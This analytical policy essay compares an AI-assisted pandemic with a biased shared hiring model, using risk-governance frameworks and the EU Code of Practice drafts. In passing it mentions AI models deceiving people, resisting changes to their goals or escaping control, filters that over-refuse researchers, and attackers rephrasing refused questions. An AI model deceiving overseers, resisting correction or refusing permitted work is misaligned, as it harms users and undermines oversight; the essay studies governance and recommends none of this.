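The objection refutes the claim that shared models cause mass unemployment, but even if the number of jobs is fixed, shared models can affect who gets them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm is not necessarily more likely to shut out a whole social group, since that depends on how extreme its bias is. They are right that a three-point gap like the one in Case B would not shut out a whole group. But a smaller injustice remains, because some people lose out on jobs to others who are no better qualified, and when employers share a model, the same people lose out at one employer after another.

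The same people may also be rejected year after year. Hedden and Raghavan doubt this, because any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work, so the people at the bottom of the list should change. But a person's ethnicity doesn't change, and the part of a low score that comes from bias against it will recur until someone corrects the model. Long unemployment drains savings, damages health and leads some people to stop looking for work, as Bommasani and colleagues note in the pymetrics study. The pymetrics records can't show how often rejected applicants stay unemployed that long, because they cover only the screening stage and not who was eventually hired.

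Creel also argues that a person whose application no human reads never had a chance at the job. Hedden and Raghavan compare such a person to a sports team that misses the playoffs but still had a chance when the season began. The comparison works for applicants who lose on merit, but less well in Case B, where 6,000 of the rejected applicants would have gone through under the rate applied to everyone else.

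### Damage to the labour market itself

If monoculture makes hiring worse for employers too, it harms the market as a whole and not only the people rejected. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* models how this could happen. Two employers hire one person each, in random order, using either their own judgment or a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. Each employer does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. Yet if both use it, the two people they hire can be worse on average than if both had relied on their own judgment, because employers judging independently find good candidates that a shared algorithm misses.

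This would be a systemic harm in a fairly strict sense, since it comes from sensible decisions interacting and no employer can fix it alone. But the result has been proved possible under certain conditions, and the simulations by Kim and colleagues only partly support it. A single randomly chosen model did worst among the language-model arrangements at matching the most suitable applicants with jobs. The latest models from five companies did best. Their errors coincided more than those of a random selection of models, but their accuracy more than made up for this.

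A shared ranking can also cause congestion, as employers pursue the same few candidates and some searches fail. None of these studies measured how much congestion AI screening causes in a real labour market. The evidence that models agree is therefore much stronger than the evidence that their agreement harms the economy.

### Four criteria and four levels

Hacker and colleagues take a broader approach, testing harms against four criteria drawn from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and complexity science. The criteria are the scale of the damage, whether it is collective, whether it is irreversible, and complexity. Damage is collective if it exceeds the sum of the individual injuries, as when an institution stops working. Complexity means that effects can cascade through connections in ways nobody can fully predict.

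They also distinguish four levels at which systemic risk can arise.

| Level | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | One widely used model fails in many places at once | A leading model's bias appears in both hiring and lending |
| Several models | Models with similar data or designs fail together | Financial firms' models react alike and make a market swing harder |
| Model and platform | An online platform spreads a model's harmful output | The chatbot Grok makes sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X |
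| Model and institution | A public body or financial firm builds a model into its decisions | Predictive policing repeats past bias in where police are sent |

Case B belongs to the single-model level, and the correlated hiring decisions that Bone and colleagues found belong to the several-models level. Case A plausibly meets all four criteria but has no obvious place among the levels, because each level describes a model that many people use or that an organisation has built into its work, whereas one user could be enough to cause a pandemic.

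Hacker and colleagues hold that a single discriminatory output isn't systemic, but that large-scale discrimination "clearly merits the label". It can reach a substantial part of a protected group, it compounds disadvantages across jobs, housing and credit, and correcting the model can't undo years of exclusion. Case B meets these conditions only in part. Its bias denies 3% of the group's applicants an interview, which may or may not be substantial. Lost pay and experience are hard to restore, but nothing in the case establishes that the damage spreads beyond hiring.

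The criteria would be of little use if every large harm met them. Hacker and colleagues test two other harms, "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact) and AI's effects on the environment, and both meet the criteria. They exclude isolated errors, even grave ones such as ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man had murdered his children, but they do so because such errors are rare.

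A better test of the criteria is a large harm that they should exclude. Suppose a tax authority's AI system overcharges 50 million people by €20 each and refunds them a month later. The total is €1 billion, but the harm is reversible, is no greater than the sum of the individual losses and leads to no further harm. The criteria exclude it, so they don't depend on size alone.

The criteria do so only if people apply them strictly. Hacker and colleagues find interconnection in discrimination because it reinforces stereotypes that affect other parts of life. One could similarly argue that the tax error makes people distrust the authority, so some stop paying and public services suffer. If a plausible story is enough to prove a connection, almost any large harm can meet the criteria. Each link therefore needs evidence, and for biased hiring the evidence is weakest for the most ambitious claims,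 which concern collective harm and cascades.

### One model or a thousand

Suppose two countries each have Case B's 200,000 applicants from the disadvantaged group, and everyone applies to ten employers. In one country, every employer uses the same biased model. In the other, employers choose among a thousand models from separate firms, and all the models have the same three-point gap but otherwise make unrelated errors. In both countries, the group loses 60,000 interviews to the bias.

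The losses fall on different people. In the one-model country, 6,000 applicants lose all ten interviews because of the bias. In the thousand-model country, most victims lose an interview or two and still get others. The bias there raises the number of applicants with no interview from about 5,650 to 8,600, an increase roughly half the size of the 6,000 in the one-model country.

Only the one-model country has a common exposure, so one update could remove the bias everywhere, and a bad update could double it overnight. In that sense, only its problem is systemic. But if "systemic" just means large-scale, both countries' problems qualify, because the total loss is the same.

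The country with a thousand separate models is also less realistic than it looks. If the models were unrelated, some would be biased against the group and others in its favour. If all thousand are biased the same way, the bias probably has a common cause, such as training data that record decades of unequal hiring. Bias among human employers is less uniform. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues cite a finding that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant rejected by one of those firms has a better chance elsewhere.

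A woman who missed one interview lost the same thing for the same bad reason in either country, so it would be odd to give her a weaker claim because a thousand firms made the mistake separately. A man who lost all ten interviews has a greater grievance, but it would be just as great if ten unrelated models had rejected him.

Knowing whether a harm is systemic therefore helps a regulator decide where to intervene more than whom to protect. The regulator would target the provider in the country with one model, and the thousand firms or their shared data in the other.

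### Weakened institutions and the next shock

Another argument for the broad category is that although one biased hiring tool threatens no system, many such harms together might. Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the four-criteria framework, develops this argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. On the decisive view, AI would cause one through a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system escaping control. On the accumulative view, smaller disruptions weaken economies, governments and public trust until a shock that a healthier society could survive causes an irreversible collapse.

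If that is right, diffuse harms can contribute to catastrophic ones, and a regulator who ignored them would miss part of the catastrophic risk. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which emissions that each seem trivial add up to a significant total.

The main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040. Fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, mass surveillance is widespread, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Private laboratories with little expertise also use AI to make deadlier pathogens, so the story includes something close to Case A. Discrimination has no heading of its own, though Kasirzadeh lists it among AI's social risks and it might count as an infringement of rights.

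A thought experiment can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but not that it is likely. Kasirzadeh also cites real cascades, such as a power station failure that spreads through an electricity grid. These show that tightly connected systems can amplify a small failure, but they don't show that biased decisions make a society less able to withstand such failures. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so no one can yet tell how close any society is to one.

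Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, make a related argument about catastrophes of every kind, from volcanic eruptions to nuclear war. They separate the hazard, the event or process that does the damage, from vulnerability, which determines how bad the result is. A system can also amplify a hazard far beyond its direct effect, as when the container ship *Ever Given* accidentally blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, costing billions of dollars in lost trade.

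Like the OECD in 2003, they count the loss of diversity as a source of vulnerability, along with global interconnection and reliance on advanced technology. A shared hiring model would create this vulnerability even if it were perfectly fair, because an outage would halt recruitment at every employer using it. Bias would have to add to vulnerability in some other way, for instance if members of the group lost trust in public institutions and ignored official advice during the pandemic in Case A.

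That route is possible, but neither work measures it. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* reports that such risks tend to build up gradually rather than strike suddenly, but this is limited support because its reviewers recorded what academic papers claimed without judging whether the claims were plausible.

Case B fits the accumulative argument especially poorly, because people can't lose trust over a bias they can't see. Trust would start to fall when a newspaper or a court exposed the bias, and the damage would then depend on how the employers and the government responded. Mass layoffs and fake news fit the argument better, because people notice them at the time.

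Even if the argument is correct, it gives victims of discrimination uncertain protection. Under it, fair hiring matters because unfairness might help bring down institutions, so discrimination against a group too small or isolated to threaten them would count for almost nothing, however severe.

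## What the IRGC framework prescribes for each harm

A regulator can choose a response to a harm without first settling whether the harm is systemic. The IRGC's risk governance framework, written in 2005 by a team led by Ortwin Renn, bases the choice mainly on how much people know about a risk and whether they agree on what that knowledge means. The European Commission has drawn on it for its risk assessment guidance, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed it when proposing new risk rules. The framework applies the same steps to every risk, so applying it to the pandemic in Case A and the biased hiring in Case B can show whether they can share an assessment process and whether that process leads to the same rules.

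### From framing the problem to managing it

The revised summary of the framework (IRGC, 2017) defines risk by the uncertainty and severity of the consequences for "something that humans value", a phrase broad enough to include a life or a job interview.

The process starts with pre-assessment. Officials, experts and affected groups define the problem and its boundaries, identify whom it concerns, choose scientific methods and look for early warnings. IRGC's example is the American mortgage crisis that began in 2007. Critics focused on the banks and their regulators, but a pre-assessment would also have covered the political pressure to extend home ownership to poorer households and how opaque the financial products were.

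Appraisal gathers evidence about both the harm and people's concerns. A risk assessment estimates the measurable damage, how likely it is and how vulnerable its victims are. A concern assessment uses surveys, focus groups and economic analysis to find out what people fear or hope for, whether they think the burdens are fair, and how they may react. The management of North Sea herring shows why both assessments matter. Regulators ignored signs of low stocks, and the fishery collapsed in 1975. When stocks fell again in 1995, regulators combined the science with an assessment of the fishermen's concerns and involved the fishermen in the decision to impose quotas. By 2003 the herring had recovered, without even a temporary closure.

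In *White Paper on Risk Governance*, a reprint of the 2005 text, Renn (2008) gives every group the same right to say what matters to it, but leaves it to people with the relevant knowledge to estimate how much an activity threatens those things. If people mind a risk more when they can't control it, an economist shouldn't overrule that preference. But an engineer's calculation of the chance of a reactor accident carries more weight than a frightened resident's guess.

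The next step is characterisation and evaluation, in which assessors describe the state of knowledge and decision-makers then judge whether the risk is acceptable as it is, tolerable if reduced, or intolerable regardless of what anyone does. Management means choosing measures, carrying them out and checking the results, which may require returning to an earlier step. IRGC wants different people to be responsible for appraisal and management, so that both stay objective and accountable.

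Communication is part of all of this, and it is easy to get wrong. In 2009, members of an Italian risk commission met local officials in L'Aquila after weeks of small tremors. The scientists explained that the evidence was uncertain, but the authorities told residents to stay calm and said the scientists did not think a major earthquake was impending. One struck six days after the meeting. A court sentenced the commission's members to prison for manslaughter, and a later ruling overturned the sentences. An AI company that reports "no evidence" that its model helps people make weapons runs a similar risk, because the public may take the statement as a promise of safety.

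### Simple, complex, uncertain and ambiguous

Characterisation sorts risks into four kinds, each with its own strategy. The circle of people involved widens from one kind to the next.

| Kind of risk | Source of the difficulty | Strategy | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Little: causes are clear and people agree on the goal | Routine rules, such as technical standards | Regulators and industry experts | Car accidents |
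| Complex | Many interacting causes | Expert modelling, and robustness through safety margins and backups | Outside scientists as well | Failures of large electricity grids |
| Uncertain | Missing data, or events that are partly random | Precaution, and resilience against surprises | Affected groups as well | Release of new organisms into the wild |
| Ambiguous | Disagreement about what the facts mean or which values should decide | Public deliberation | Civil society as well | Genetically modified crops |

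The kinds of risk describe knowledge about a hazard rather than the hazard itself, so a risk can move from one kind to another as research advances. Most risks combine several kinds, and IRGC recommends planning around the dominant one. Renn calls a risk "simple" when the possible harm is obvious, nobody disputes the values and little uncertainty remains, so road accidents are a simple risk no matter how many people they kill.

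Robustness protects against a threat whose size is roughly known, as when an engineer designs a building to withstand the strongest earthquake expected. Resilience is for threats nobody has identified, and it relies on general strengths such as flexible emergency services, several ways of meeting the same need and, in a body, a strong immune system. Precaution, the other half of the strategy for uncertain risks, addresses the source of the risk. It means taking small steps that people can reverse if they turn out to be mistakes.

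Better experiments can reduce uncertainty about how a chemical affects people, but they can't remove uncertainty due to chance. Renn gives terrorism, sabotage and earthquakes as examples of risks where research can't remove a large share of the uncertainty.

Ambiguity also takes two forms. It is interpretative when experts accept a measurement but disagree about what it means. For example, electromagnetic fields can make brain neurons more active, and it is unclear whether that is an injury or a harmless response. Ambiguity is normative when people disagree about values. The statistics on bicycle helmets are fairly clear, yet some countries leave the choice to cyclists and others are more paternalistic. Scientists can work on disputes about meaning, but disputes about values have to go to a wider public.

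### Six classes from Greek myth

Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, classify risks more finely, using a scheme from the German government's advisory council on global environmental change. Besides the usual probability and damage, its criteria include how widely the damage spreads, how long it lasts, whether anyone can undo it, and whether those who benefit also bear the risk. Risks with similar extreme features share a class named after a figure from Greek myth.

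| Class | Typical features | Examples | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Very unlikely but disastrous | Nuclear plants, dams | Rely on scientific analysis to manage the danger |
| Cyclops | Damage large and fairly well known, probability uncertain | Earthquakes, infectious diseases, biological weapons | Combine scientific analysis with precaution |
| Pythia | Damage and probability both uncertain | Sudden climate shifts | Apply the precautionary principle |
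| Pandora | Widespread, lasting and irreversible damage, often discovered late | Some human interventions in the environment | Apply the precautionary principle |
| Cassandra | Damage and probability both high, but the effects come late | Loss of biodiversity | Use public discussion to make people face the danger |
| Medusa | Experts see little danger but the public is afraid | Electromagnetic fields | Use public discussion to build trust |

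Case A belongs in the Cyclops class, whose examples include both infectious diseases and biological weapons. Case B fits none of the classes. Klinke and Renn exclude small accidents that together claim many victims because the activity behind them is so common, such as car accidents. They also exclude damage that is almost certain to happen, reasoning that if it is large, it is plainly unacceptable and needs no subtle analysis.

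Case B matches both exclusions, since its individual injuries are limited and its bias denies people interviews every year. The omission shouldn't count against the applicants. Klinke and Renn built the classes for risks that are hard to judge, and a harm can be left out because the right response is already obvious.

The Cassandra class comes closest to Case B, because it covers dangers that people ignore even though someone could have measured them. But the damage in that class comes later, whereas applicants in Case B are losing interviews now. Their harm goes unnoticed because nobody has compared the rejections.

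### Pandemics, salmonella and obesity

IRGC (2018) wrote its guidelines only for systemic risks, and for firms and public bodies that operate inside systems prone to sudden change. An organisation first explores the system around it and develops scenarios of how that system might evolve. It then sets its goals and decides how much risk and uncertainty it will tolerate. Next, it works out strategies with others in the system and prepares for unexpected obstacles and sudden shifts. It decides on a strategy, tests it, monitors the results and adapts. The order is flexible, and a coordinator, whom IRGC calls a "navigator", keeps the steps connected.

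The scenarios mostly describe how one failure could lead to another, and IRGC wants unlikely ones included. They don't need probabilities, which suits Case A, where an official can trace how a pandemic would strain hospitals, food supplies and police forces without knowing whether its yearly chance is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

IRGC also sets out which risks need this treatment. Systemic risks spread by contagion through closely connected systems, and their effects can be out of proportion to their causes. IRGC's examples are pandemics, the 2008 financial crisis, cybersecurity, climate change, the collapse of the Aral Sea and the depletion of fish stocks. Conventional risks are familiar and have stable remedies, so standard regulation is enough. Examples include bicycle theft, salmonella infection, car accidents and obesity.

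Scale therefore doesn't make a risk systemic. Obesity is on the conventional list, even though it affects far more people than the drying of the Aral Sea did. This conflicts with the looser usage in AI policy, where "systemic" often means little more than "large-scale".

Salmonella and pandemics are the most useful comparison for the two AI cases, since both are infections. People mostly catch salmonella from food. One supplier's contaminated eggs may sicken hundreds of households in the same week, but the outbreak soon ends once inspectors trace and withdraw the eggs. Removing the original source of a pandemic does little once the infection passes from person to person. Case A is literally a pandemic, while Case B resembles the contaminated eggs because one faulty product harms many separate people and the remedy is at the source.

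Obesity is a less convincing entry. IRGC describes conventional risks as having proven remedies, but obesity has risen for decades in most countries, and its causes include food prices, working patterns and city design. It seems a risk can have many interacting causes and no reliable cure without spreading like a financial panic, so two columns are probably too few.

Case B could also move towards the systemic column. Suppose the software firm retrains its model every year on the people whom employers hired. Members of the disadvantaged group would appear less often among the successful examples, so the model might rate them lower, and the next year's examples would include even fewer of them. The three-point gap could then grow each year instead of staying fixed. Nothing in Case B establishes that this happens, but a regulator would have good reason to ask about it.

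IRGC adds that systemic risks "do not attract the same level of attention as catastrophic events". It treats the two as distinct, whereas the AI Act's systemic risk category includes catastrophes. IRGC says systemic risks get less attention because people expect causes to lie close to their effects, and because nobody has the authority to act on a whole system when everyone is responsible for part of it. Both reasons apply to Case B, the conventional risk, at least as well as to Case A. Similarly, Renn reports that people more or less accept road deaths spread over a year, but would object far more strongly if the same number died at once.

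### Cases A and B, stage by stage

The 2005 white paper almost excludes Case B before the process begins. Renn confines IRGC's work to risks with physical consequences for human life, health, and the natural and built environment, and includes effects on social institutions or psychological well-being only if they accompany physical ones. A missed interview involves no physical harm. But a footnote allows others to extend the framework to social risks, and Renn's list of hazards includes "humiliation" and "stigmatising" alongside terrorism. The broader 2017 definition removes the difficulty.

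In pre-assessment, officials have to draw a boundary around each problem. For Case A, it should include the model's provider, the laboratories and suppliers an attacker might use, and the health services that would detect an outbreak. For Case B, it has to include every employer that uses the model, because no single employer can easily detect the bias. An early warning in Case A may come from the provider noticing a user asking a suspicious series of questions about viruses, but in Case B there is no warning until someone pools the employers' records.

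The two cases also differ in appraisal. Renn lists several ways to estimate a probability, from records of past performance to expert judgement and invented scenarios. Case B allows the simplest, since 200,000 applications a year provide a record. Case A has no record, so assessors must build the estimate from parts. If ten people a year try to cause a pandemic with a model's help, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of success, the yearly risk is about one in 10,000. If 100 people try, each with a one in 10,000 chance, it is about one in 100. No existing evidence rules out either pair of figures.

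Concern assessment also gives different results for the two cases. Renn describes a British government checklist for public concerns that includes dread, fairness, and trust in the organisations managing a risk. Case A would score very high on dread, while Case B would score high on concern about fairness, but only if the assessors first told applicants about the bias. Applicants who don't know about the bias can't object to it, so assessors who waited for complaints would mistake their silence for a lack of concern.

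At the evaluation stage, both cases probably count as tolerable only with safeguards, since few people would give up general-purpose models altogether because of either. But the reasons differ. In Case A, the model's benefits have to outweigh a small chance of mass death, which safeguards can reduce but not remove. In Case B, the screening tool may be worth keeping, but the bias has no benefit to weigh, and the firm can correct it without giving up the tool.

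The kind of risk then determines how it should be managed. Precaution in Case A might mean releasing a new model to a small group of users first, so that the provider can withdraw it if tests reveal dangerous abilities. Case B needs a rule requiring someone to compare interview rates regularly and correct unjustified gaps.

The cases also differ in communication, which IRGC wants to be as open as possible. Publishing interview rates by ethnic group would help the applicants in Case B, because most of them could not learn of the bias any other way. Publishing exactly which questions got past a model's safeguards in Case A could help the next attacker. IRGC lists confidential information among the matters risk communicators must consider, but gives no rule for when openness conflicts with safety.

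So a single process can handle both harms, asking useful questions about each, and at almost every stage the answers point to different measures.

### Is Case A uncertain and Case B ambiguous?

At first glance, Case A seems to fit under uncertainty and Case B under ambiguity. Nobody disputes that a pandemic killing ten million people would be terrible, but nobody knows how likely one is. With biased hiring, an auditor can measure the gap, but people disagree about what it means. One official could see a three-point gap as a serious injustice and another as unremarkable. The ratio of the two interview rates in Case B is nine-tenths, so an official who relied only on the American four-fifths rule might not investigate.

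The half about Case A is mostly right. Research can reduce some of the uncertainty in Case A, since experiments can measure how much a model helps someone with little training. Other uncertainties will remain, such as how many people will decide to attack. The case is also complex, because the outcome depends on the virus, the attacker's skill, and how quickly health services respond.

But Case A also raises disputes over values. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests but also refuses one in ten questions from vaccine researchers. Better evidence would show how much harm the delays do, but scientists and officials could still disagree about who should decide which research goes ahead. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, raises a similar conflict. Universities and small firms can then study and adapt the model without asking permission, but the company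 can no longer withdraw it or keep the filter in place. Precaution is a reason to avoid irreversible steps, while supporters of openness may reply that leaving powerful models in a few companies' hands is also dangerous.

These disputes are about the remedy for Case A, not whether the harm is bad. Renn's account allows for such disputes. He holds that choosing between measures for any kind of risk involves weighing effectiveness, fairness and cost, and he considers public involvement especially important at that stage. IRGC takes a similar approach to gene drives, a technique for spreading an altered gene through a wild population. Their effects on ecosystems are uncertain, and IRGC recommends safety tests, adaptable rules and early public discussion of whether to use them at all. By the same reasoning, Case A can be an uncertain risk whose remedies need deliberation.

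The half about Case B is weaker. A 2000 directive already requires EU countries to prohibit ethnic discrimination in recruitment, so the basic value is settled. Renn describes simple risks as those where statistics supply the data, the law sets the goal, and the manager's task is to make sure people apply the measures. As described, Case B closely fits that description, because the model rejects applicants who are as well qualified as those it accepts.

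Real cases are less clear because someone has to decide who is equally qualified. Suppose the model marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, and the disadvantaged group has more gaps because employers discriminated against it in the past. The employer may answer that recent experience predicts good work. EU law allows neutral criteria that disadvantage a group if they serve a legitimate aim and are appropriate and necessary. Whether this criterion qualifies is a dispute about both evidence and values, so Case B is ambiguous here.

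Case B is therefore simple where the law is clear and ambiguous elsewhere. The distinction matters because the framework prescribes deliberation for ambiguous risks, and IRGC itself warns of "paralysis by analysis", in which too inclusive a process leads to indecision. If a regulator opened all of Case B to public debate and the debate took two years, about 12,000 people would miss interviews during that time. Enforcing the settled part of the law immediately and debating the criteria separately would prevent most of those missed interviews.

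### Adapting to an attack

For systemic risks, IRGC's 2018 comparison recommends focusing on "adaptation and transformation" of the organisation and the system. This sounds like the wrong advice for Case A. People may have to adapt to a drier climate, but a society that can stop someone from releasing a virus should do that first.

The full guidelines are more balanced than the comparison. IRGC's summary of them lists prevention first among the active interventions, followed by mitigation, adaptation and transformation, and the guidelines recommend adaptation where prevention is impossible or too expensive. But prevention there mostly means keeping a system from tipping into a worse state, for example by strengthening its capacity to absorb change. The standard examples are floods, fisheries and climate. Attackers, unlike floods, look for weak points, and one who meets a refusal can rephrase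 the question or try another model. IRGC's 2017 summary recognises intentional harm, including terrorism, as one source of risk, but the four strategies depend on what people know about a risk, not on whether anyone intends it.

Much of the difficulty disappears once it is clear whom the advice is for. The guidelines help an organisation protect itself from changes around it, and its board decides how much risk to tolerate. Adapting is sensible for a hospital, a health ministry or a food distributor facing Case A. They can store protective equipment, plan for staff shortages and watch for unusual illness, all of which would also help in a natural pandemic. The model's provider, however, contributes to the risk, and other people would bear most of the harm. If its board set the tolerable level of risk, it would be deciding for people who have no vote on the board.

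Relying only on prevention would also be a mistake. IRGC notes that higher dykes can encourage people to build on flood-prone land, so losses are larger when a dyke fails. A government that trusted AI safeguards completely and let its stocks of medical equipment run down would make the same mistake.

The cases also differ in how many companies have to act. Renn observes that an airline's safety from terrorism depends partly on security at other airlines and airports, which reduces each airline's incentive to invest in its own security. He suggests government standards, backed by independent inspections and insurance.

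The same problem arises in Case A. Suppose ten companies offer equally capable models and nine install perfect filters. An attacker who can use any of the ten will go to the one without a filter, so the nine filters will prevent nothing. In Case B, suppose ten equally popular screening tools share the three-point gap and nine firms close it. That prevents about 5,400 of the 6,000 missed interviews, whatever the tenth firm does.

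## How the EU's definition and Code of Practice divide the two harms

Between November 2024 and July 2025, independent experts tried to write one procedure for every harm that counts as a systemic risk under the AI Act. The European Commission had appointed them to draft the Code of Practice, which AI companies can follow voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Nine of them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the chapter on safety and security.

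The Code of Practice tested the single category in practice, because it had to turn the Act's broad definition into instructions a company could follow. It began with one list that put large-scale discrimination beside weapons of mass destruction. The final version requires signatories to assess four risks in every case, and discrimination is not one of them.

### From one list to two

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), which the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) dates to 14 November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, the automation of AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The discrimination entry was a single line about "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies". The list covered both Case A and Case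 B.

The first draft also had neutral terms for describing risks, which could be sudden or gradual, open or hidden, intended or unintended, and either likely and mild or unlikely and severe. A provider could have described Case A as sudden, intended, unlikely and severe, and Case B as hidden, unintended and likely, without implying that either was less systemic. The drafters were still undecided on what makes a risk systemic and asked for advice. But they already wanted stricter measures for "uncertain risks of severe harm", so even then the shared label did not mean identical rules.

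Critics found the list unbalanced. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the drafters addressed bias last and narrowly, although researchers had already documented it in existing models (CDT 2024). In *EU AI Act* (2024), Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, pointed out that three of the six entries mainly involved malicious users. It expected most systemic harm to come from companies deploying immature AI on a huge scale without malicious intent, as in Case B. But it doubted that anyone could measure discrimination in a model without knowing how people would use the model.

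Oliver and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) is dated 19 December 2024, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). It cut the list to five by folding automated AI research into "loss of human oversight", and it gave discrimination a proper definition. The entry covered large-scale illegal discrimination that results from a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave rather than what it can do. Its two examples, both of which match Case B, were the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions and a model that passes illegal patterns on to many products built on it.

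The definition covered only discrimination that was illegal and large-scale, though the drafters gave no number for "large". It excluded lawful expression, art and science, so a novel with a bigoted narrator would not count. It also excluded intentional misuse. If an employer told the model to reject everyone from one ethnic group, the employer would be breaking the law, but the provider would not have to treat this as a systemic risk of discrimination.

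The second draft also introduced criteria that suit catastrophic harms better than diffuse ones. The drafters asked whether a harm happens quickly, sets off further harm, is hard to reverse, and can come from a few people or events. Case A meets all four criteria. Case B is slow and partly reversible, nothing in it shows that it would set off further harm, and it meets the last criterion only if the provider's training of one biased model counts as an event. The drafters treated the criteria as considerations, not strict tests, so discrimination stayed on the list.

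In March 2025, Oliver and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed discrimination from its selected risks, which were now weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The draft instead included "risk to non-discrimination" as an example on a separate list of "other types of risks for potential consideration". Signatories had to take up a risk from that list only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

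The drafters explained that they wanted to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and that they had found that some of the other risks, though serious, were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws".

In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) suspect pressure from industry. They report that a participant at a workshop on the Code spoke of reducing demands on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. One unnamed participant's remark is weak evidence of the drafters' motives. Critics also called the new list "optional". This was not quite right, because signatories had to assess any risk that met both conditions, although each company would judge for itself whether a risk met them.

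| Version | Place of discrimination | What a signatory had to do |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six systemic risks | Treat it as systemic |
| Second draft, December 2024 | One of five selected risks, with a definition | Assess it and set a level at which it becomes unacceptable |
| Third draft, March 2025 | An example on a list of other risks | Assess it if it was foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities |
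| Final Code, July 2025 | An example in Appendix 1.1, absent from the four risks in Appendix 1.4 | Consider it, and assess it fully only if the company identifies it as systemic |

### The two routes in Measure 2.1

Measure 2.1 of the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out two routes by which a risk can reach full assessment.

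One route is the fixed list of four "specified systemic risks" in Appendix 1.4: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Every signatory must assess all four for every covered model. Case A takes this route because the weapons entry includes making it much easier for malicious people to develop and use biological weapons. The provider must write scenarios, gather evidence, test the model and decide whether the risk is acceptable, even if its managers think an AI-assisted pandemic is far-fetched.

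In the other route, the company identifies systemic risks itself. It first lists risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must draw on examples in Appendix 1.1, which include major accidents, privacy, non-discrimination and the environment. It must also consider past incidents, similar models and any relevant information from the AI Office. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic.

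Case B takes this longer route. The provider puts discrimination on its list and finds that the Code's sources of systemic risk include "discriminatory bias" and the number of businesses that use a model. It then checks whether the risk has three essential characteristics taken from the Act's definition, one of which is being specific to high-impact capabilities. If it concludes that an older model is just as biased, it can decide that the risk lacks this characteristic and stop there.

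Case B goes through the same scenarios, analysis and decision on acceptability as Case A only if the provider identifies the risk as systemic. The Code specifies in advance that weapons risks are systemic, but it leaves each provider to decide whether discrimination is a systemic risk for each model. Two providers whose models have the same bias could therefore reach opposite answers.

The fixed list separates catastrophic from diffuse harm less neatly than critics sometimes suggest. Harmful manipulation covers the distortion of beliefs across large populations and can consist of millions of small influences. The drafters can't have excluded discrimination just because it comes from a model's tendencies, since loss of control may also come from a model's tendencies, such as deceiving people or resisting changes to its goals. They distinguish manipulation from biased hiring mainly because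 they think better models make manipulation more dangerous.

The final Code gave discrimination somewhat more weight than the third draft did. It added "reach-dependent" to the secondary characteristics that can help show a risk is systemic, and its list of risk sources now includes capabilities that could seriously and persistently infringe fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues describe the outcome as a compromise between those who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and those who wanted equal attention to fundamental rights. They doubt that this indirect route will lead companies to examine discrimination in practice.

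### Do other laws deal with discrimination better?

The claim that other laws work better is at least a sensible reason for treating the two harms differently. In Case A, criminal law applies to the attacker, but it doesn't require the provider to check beforehand whether its model helps people produce viruses. In Case B, the software firm and the employers also have legal duties, and they can measure the bias more directly than the provider can.

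Those other laws have limits. The EU's ban on ethnic discrimination in recruitment helps only applicants who suspect discrimination, and those in Case B have no reason to. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts significant decisions made entirely by machine, but an employer may avoid that restriction by having a manager genuinely review the results. The GDPR also restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, which an auditor would need in order to compare interview rates.

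CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) reviews the other laws the drafters named. The Digital Services Act requires only very large online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risk. The Digital Markets Act regulates a few dominant technology companies and does not require them to assess effects on fundamental rights. That leaves the AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems, which cover hiring tools.

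CDT finds gaps there as well. Public authorities and some private organisations that use high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights, but this duty would not cover most private employers in Case B. The makers of high-risk systems must manage only the risks they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users technical information, which CDT concludes would exclude a bias in the underlying model.

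That conclusion seems too strong. The software firm in Case B can compare pass rates between groups, adapt the model differently or switch to another one. In their research on shared components, Bommasani and colleagues found that the way developers adapted a model affected how similar the outcomes were. CDT has a better point about information. Under the third draft, model providers had to record how they looked for bias in their training data, but they didn't have to share this with the firms that build products on the model. A firm could still find the three-point gap in its own tool, but would struggle to trace the cause or pick a less biased model.

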